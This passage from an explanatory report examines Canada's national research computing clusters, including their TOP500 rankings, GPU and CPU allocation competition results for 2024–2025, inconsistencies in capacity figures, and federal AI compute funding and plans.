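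Linpack scores can also be misleading for research that does not involve AI. Rorqual scored 0.13 petaflops on HPCG, less than 2% of its Linpack score. HPCG depends more than Linpack on moving data in and out of memory, as many simulations do.

### Does Canada lag behind?

Critics who argue that Canada lags in supercomputing can point to these ranks. When Fir opened, SFU News' *Canada’s fastest academic supercomputer is now online at SFU after $80m upgrades* (2025) called it the only Canadian system in the world's top 100. By November 2025 the telecoms company Telus had a faster system, which TOP500 ranked 78th, the position Fir had held that June. By June 2026 Fir had fallen out of the top 100. The United States had 163 systems on the November 2026 list, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

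Harvard is a more telling comparison because it is a single university. Its two Kempner AI clusters scored 19.45 and 16.29 petaflops on the June 2026 list, a total of 35.7. The GPU nodes of Fir, Trillium and Rorqual, which serve researchers across Canada, scored a combined 36.4.

Canada didn't build these machines to top a ranking. The Alliance spreads its money over several sites and serves thousands of research groups, most of which need a modest amount of computing. A single enormous machine would rank higher, but it wouldn't necessarily shorten the wait for a researcher who needs one GPU for a few hours. According to a University of Waterloo statement carried by Education News Canada (2025), Nibi is open to researchers across the country.

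This explains why each cluster ranks low, but the combined capacity is also small. All five Canadian entries total about 58 petaflops, roughly 3% of the score of El Capitan, the fastest American machine. The original 1,504 H100 GPUs amount to one for every 17 of the 26,000 researchers the Alliance supports, although many of those researchers don't use GPUs.

The ranking probably understates the gap in AI computing, because many of the largest AI systems aren't on it. The Next Platform points out in *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) that it covers only machines whose owners submitted results. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links the shortage of new entries in November 2026 to AI data centres, which are taking much of the new hardware. According to 翁, Epoch AI estimates that the world's installed AI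 computing capacity equals more than 15 million H100s. The four clusters opened with about one ten-thousandth of that.

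## Allocation records and the GPU capacity added since

The 2025 Resource Allocation Competition was the first to allocate time on the new clusters. Researchers requested more than twice the GPU time that the national systems could supply, but less CPU time than was available. The renewal therefore ended a long CPU shortage but only eased the GPU shortage.

The Alliance reported these figures in *Results of the Digital Research Alliance of Canada 2025 Resource Allocation Competition*. Its *RAC Annual Reports* page also lists a newer report, on the 2026 competition. The table compares the 2025 figures with those in the Alliance's *2024 Resource Allocations Competition Results*, which covers the last competition for the old clusters.

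| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 670 | 702 |
| CPU capacity (core-years) | 232,560 | 700,192 |
| CPU time requested | 444,810 | 491,353 |
| CPU time awarded | 189,102 | 416,260 |
| Share of CPU requests awarded | 43% | 84% |
| GPU capacity (RGU-years) | 6,164 | 19,475 |
| GPU time requested | 23,990 | 43,862 |
| GPU time awarded | 5,022 | 13,673 |
| Share of GPU requests awarded | 21% | 31% |

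The national systems had 5,843 faculty users at the start of 2025, so at most about one in eight applied for an allocation. The rest relied on opportunistic use, which these figures don't cover.

CPU capacity tripled while requests grew by only 10%. In every competition from 2016 to 2024, researchers had requested more CPU time than was available. The Alliance still trimmed the 2025 requests, though much less than before, and gave no CPU time to applications that scored below 2.1 out of 5 (the average was 3.9). The Alliance left 41% of CPU capacity unawarded, though the processors weren't necessarily idle. When Scott visited Trillium in 2026, about 1,500 jobs were waiting in its queue.

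The Alliance awarded the largest share of requested GPU capacity since 2017, although it calculated the earlier percentages in GPUs rather than RGUs. The total amount awarded, which is a better measure of progress because it doesn't depend on how much applicants ask for, rose 2.7-fold in a year.

In both years, however, researchers received less than the Alliance awarded them. In 2024 the Alliance counted awards in full even where it expected a cluster to be shut down for part of the year, and the 2025 awards started at least four months late. The rise from 21% to 31% therefore compares the amounts awarded, which were higher than the amounts received.

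### Demand for GPUs on each cluster

| Cluster | Capacity (RGU-years) | Requested | Awarded | Share of requests awarded | Share of capacity awarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fir | 7,808 | 17,427 | 5,342 | 31% | 68% |
| Rorqual | 3,953 | 9,582 | 3,200 | 33% | 81% |
| Nibi | 3,514 | 7,245 | 2,573 | 36% | 73% |
| Trillium | 2,928 | 3,766 | 1,277 | 34% | 44% |
| Narval | 1,272 | 5,842 | 1,281 | 22% | 101% |
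| Total | 19,475 | 43,862 | 13,673 | 31% | 70% |

The Alliance held back 30% of GPU capacity, equal to about 475 H100s, for opportunistic use and for award holders who exceed their share. Holding back 20%, its aim in 2023, would have raised the share of requests met to only about 36%. Awarding every GPU for the whole year would have met only 44%.

Requests are an unreliable measure of need. The Alliance says that applicants find it hard to estimate how many GPUs they need, and that most ask for too many and then underuse them. It said the same in 2024 and gave no measurements of GPU use in either year. The claim is still plausible, because a group that expects to get a quarter of its request has a reason to inflate it. The Alliance tries to counter this by considering each group's past GPU use, size, research area and technical case. That may make it harder for new groups to win large awards,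 and the Alliance advises applicants to start using GPUs before they apply.

The Trillium figures suggest that a shortage of GPUs was not the only reason for small awards. Trillium had enough GPU capacity to meet 78% of requests, but the Alliance awarded only 34% of the amount requested and left more than half of the capacity unallocated. Reviewers may have thought the requests too large, or the Alliance may have cut requests by similar proportions on every cluster, regardless of local demand. The Alliance can also move awards between clusters, so the requests and awards listed for Trillium may not come from the same projects.

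The change of hardware probably inflated requests too. From 2021 to 2024, researchers asked for 9,000 to 10,000 GPU-years annually. In 2025 they asked for about 4,600 GPU-years, 3,100 on H100s and 1,500 on A100s. That was about half as many GPUs as in 2024 but nearly twice as much computing capacity. Some researchers may have needed more computing, while others may have had programs that use one GPU at a time and had to ask for a larger GPU than they needed.

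The requests may also understate demand, because they exclude groups that need less than the minimum and groups that didn't think an application was worth the effort. Applications fell by 37 in 2024, when the Alliance raised the minimum, and almost returned to their previous level a year later. Waiting times and measured GPU use would show the size of the shortage more clearly than requests, but the Alliance includes neither in its annual results.

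### Inconsistent capacity figures

The Alliance gives two figures for GPU capacity in its 2024 results, 4,237 RGU-years in the summary and 6,164 in the tables. Capacity grew 4.6-fold by 2025 if the first is right and 3.2-fold if the second is. The second is more credible because it equals the combined capacity of the four clusters listed, and because the Alliance awarded 5,022 RGU-years that year, more than the first figure would have allowed.

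Narval's 2025 figure is also too low. Its 636 A100s are worth 2,544 RGU, but the Alliance listed half that, 1,272. It also halved Narval's listed CPU cores, from 61,760 a year earlier to 30,880. This explains how it could award 101% of Narval's GPU capacity and 113% of its CPU capacity. The Alliance doesn't explain the lower figures, but it may have expected the power shortage that restricted Narval in early 2025 to continue.

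With all of Narval included, the 2025 capacity would be 20,747 RGU-years, enough to meet 47% of requests. The Alliance's awards would then account for 66% of capacity rather than 70%. With either correction, requests were still more than double the supply.

Leaving Narval out gives a clearer measure of the renewal. Cedar, Graham and Béluga had 4,068 RGU-years of GPU capacity in the 2024 competition, and the four new clusters had 18,203 in 2025, about 4.5 times as much. Adding Mist, which the Alliance left out of its 2024 GPU table, to the 2024 total reduces the ratio to about four. Mashchenko's rounded totals had implied a ratio of more than five.

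### The cost of GPU time

Researchers pay nothing for their awards, but the Alliance puts a value on them. For 2025 it used $1,167.07 per RGU-year, so an H100 for a year is worth

12.2 × $1,167.07 ≈ $14,200.

That is about $1.63 an hour if the GPU runs all year. The minimum GPU request of 25 RGU-years, about two H100s, is worth around $29,200. All the GPU time awarded in 2025 is worth $16.0 million, compared with $45.7 million for the CPU time.

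The Alliance describes these rates as averages of capital and operating costs across its facilities, not market prices. They probably do not reflect the cost of the new clusters. Every rate, from CPU time to tape storage, rose by 1.9% between 2024 and 2025, so the Alliance seems to have raised its old rates uniformly even though the equipment had changed almost completely.

Among smaller projects in the 2026 competition, for example, a Dalhousie University group that uses AI to study the welfare of dairy cows and poultry won 10 RGU-years and 558 core-years on Narval, according to A2I2's *Suresh Neethirajan Awarded National High-Performance Computing Allocation through DRAC* (2026). The GPU part equals the use of two and a half A100s, or less than one H100, for a year. The Alliance valued the award at about $184,500. The computing time would be worth about $73,000 at the 2025 rates, so the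 total may include storage, or the rates may have risen sharply.

### The $83.6 million agreement for AI

In 2025 the federal government began paying for AI computing separately from the renewal. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Grants and Contributions* database records an agreement to give the Alliance $83,558,934 between April 2025 and March 2028. The money comes from the Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, a $2 billion plan to expand computing capacity in Canada for researchers and companies.

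Only about half of the agreement's funding was for new AI computers. The Alliance's *Accelerated AI Investments* page lists a hardware budget of up to $40 million for 2025–26. The agreement also covers the pilot storage grid at Western University and six other institutions, a prototype platform for managing research data, and support for research software.

The Alliance invited seven institutions to bid for the hardware funding and wanted the winner to install the equipment by the end of March 2026, according to *The Alliance invites proposals to expand artificial intelligence compute resources*. The whole budget appears to have gone to the University of Toronto. The university's *AI compute infrastructure at U of T receives $42.5 million federal investment* lists $40 million for 2025–26 and $2.5 million over the next two years for staff and operations. The university is adding $100,000,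 far less than the matching funds that the renewal required.

Most of the money is for Nvidia GPUs, which SciNet will house with Trillium, and some is for storage. Timothy Chan, an associate vice-president at the university, expected the purchase to triple Trillium's GPU capacity by spring 2026, according to BetaKit's *Feds commit $42.5 million to expand AI compute infrastructure*. The Logic (2025) reported that the number of chips would more than double and the new ones would be more powerful. The two forecasts are compatible because capacity can triple without tripling the number of chips if each new chip is faster than an H100.

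The H100s already in the national clusters can train models with billions of parameters, although few academic groups could get enough of them at once. Chan also told BetaKit that training such models "was not possible before in the Canadian academic ecosystem", which is too strong. Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, said the new system would support training models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

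The expanded cluster could hold such a model in memory, but training one from scratch would take most of a year's planning and much of the cluster's capacity. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter as Chinchilla was, needs about 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations. If Trillium's training speed triples to that of 756 H100s, each running at 40% of its peak, the training would occupy the entire GPU section for around six months. Adapting an existing model of that size is much more realistic.

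### GPUs in service in late 2026

SciNet (2025) expected the Toronto expansion to be delivered and installed in the first half of 2026, but it missed that target. In June, SciNet (2026) was still shutting down Trillium to prepare for it. The installation schedule called for about 20 days of shutdowns between late May and late July, including a tentative two-week closure of Trillium's compute nodes. In late June, a technical fault delayed Trillium's return from one of these shutdowns.

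In late August, SciNet still listed Trillium with its original 252 GPUs. By mid-November, SciNet's status page showed Trillium running normally but listed no separate AI system. The new GPUs were therefore probably not yet open to researchers, though they may have been added to Trillium without a separate listing. The Alliance did not offer a separate AI cluster in its 2026 competition either.

Rorqual has gained 48 H100s since it opened, which add about 586 RGU. They were probably funded from another source, since Toronto's grant matches the full AI hardware budget. The national clusters had 1,552 H100s and 636 A100s in May 2026, based on the node counts in *Why the Trillium Cluster is Different* (van Zon, 2026). Their combined capacity was about 21,500 RGU, 10% more than the Alliance's 2025 figure, but most of the difference comes from counting all of Narval.

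If the Toronto expansion triples Trillium's RGU capacity, it will add about 6,100 RGU and bring the national total to roughly 27,600. That would still be 63% of what researchers requested in 2025.

### Clusters run with the AI institutes

Canada's three national AI institutes also have clusters for academic research, under a separate program called the Pan-Canadian AI Compute Environment (PAICE). The Alliance's *National systems* page lists all three as in production:

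| Cluster | Institute | Location |
|---|---|---|
| TamIA | Mila | Université Laval |
| Killarney | Vector Institute | University of Toronto |
| Vulcan | Amii | University of Alberta |

Mila launched TamIA first, in a former particle accelerator silo on the Laval campus. Its waste heat warms other buildings there. Vulcan followed in April 2025 and Killarney in June. Killarney has 80 H100s and 672 smaller L40S GPUs, which lack the H100's fast direct links between GPUs. It has far more GPUs than Trillium but fewer of the kind best suited to training large models.

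The Resource Allocation Competition doesn't cover these clusters, and the capacity totals above exclude them. Researchers need separate permission to use them. Killarney is open to Vector-affiliated Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, who are leading AI researchers supported by a federally funded program. People in AI programs at Canadian universities and those who apply AI methods in other fields are also eligible. A faculty member must obtain an allocation from an AI institute or apply for general access.

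PAICE gives AI researchers computing capacity in addition to the national clusters, and may relieve some of the pressure on those clusters. Researchers who need GPUs for conventional simulations, such as chemists, gain little directly but could benefit if AI groups move their work to PAICE.

### Plans for larger systems

The federal government plans to spend up to $705 million on a new public supercomputer through its AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program, more than eight times the value of the Alliance's AI agreement. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Program guide* lists more AI computing capacity and fast delivery among the priorities. The government announced in April 2026 that applications were open (Education News Canada, 2026), but the program does not offer researchers any computing time yet.

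The competition is open to companies as well as universities and non-profits, so the Alliance is not guaranteed to run what gets built. The Alliance told members in its *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Infrastructure Program SOI Post-Submission Town Hall* (2025) that it had submitted a statement of interest that year. It argues for a single public facility that researchers across the country would access through the Alliance's existing national role.

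Simon Fraser University, which runs Fir, signed a memorandum of understanding with Queen's University in March 2026 (Rideout, 2026, *Queen’s and Simon Fraser University partner to strengthen Canada’s supercomputing capabilities*). The two will apply to the program together, according to SFU News (2026). They want to build a system for research and industry. The benefit to academics would depend on how much time the operator reserved for them and whether they could apply for it through the Alliance's competition.

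Canada also joined EuroHPC, the European supercomputing partnership, in October 2026. Membership may let Canadian academics compete for time on European machines, but it adds no GPUs to the national clusters.
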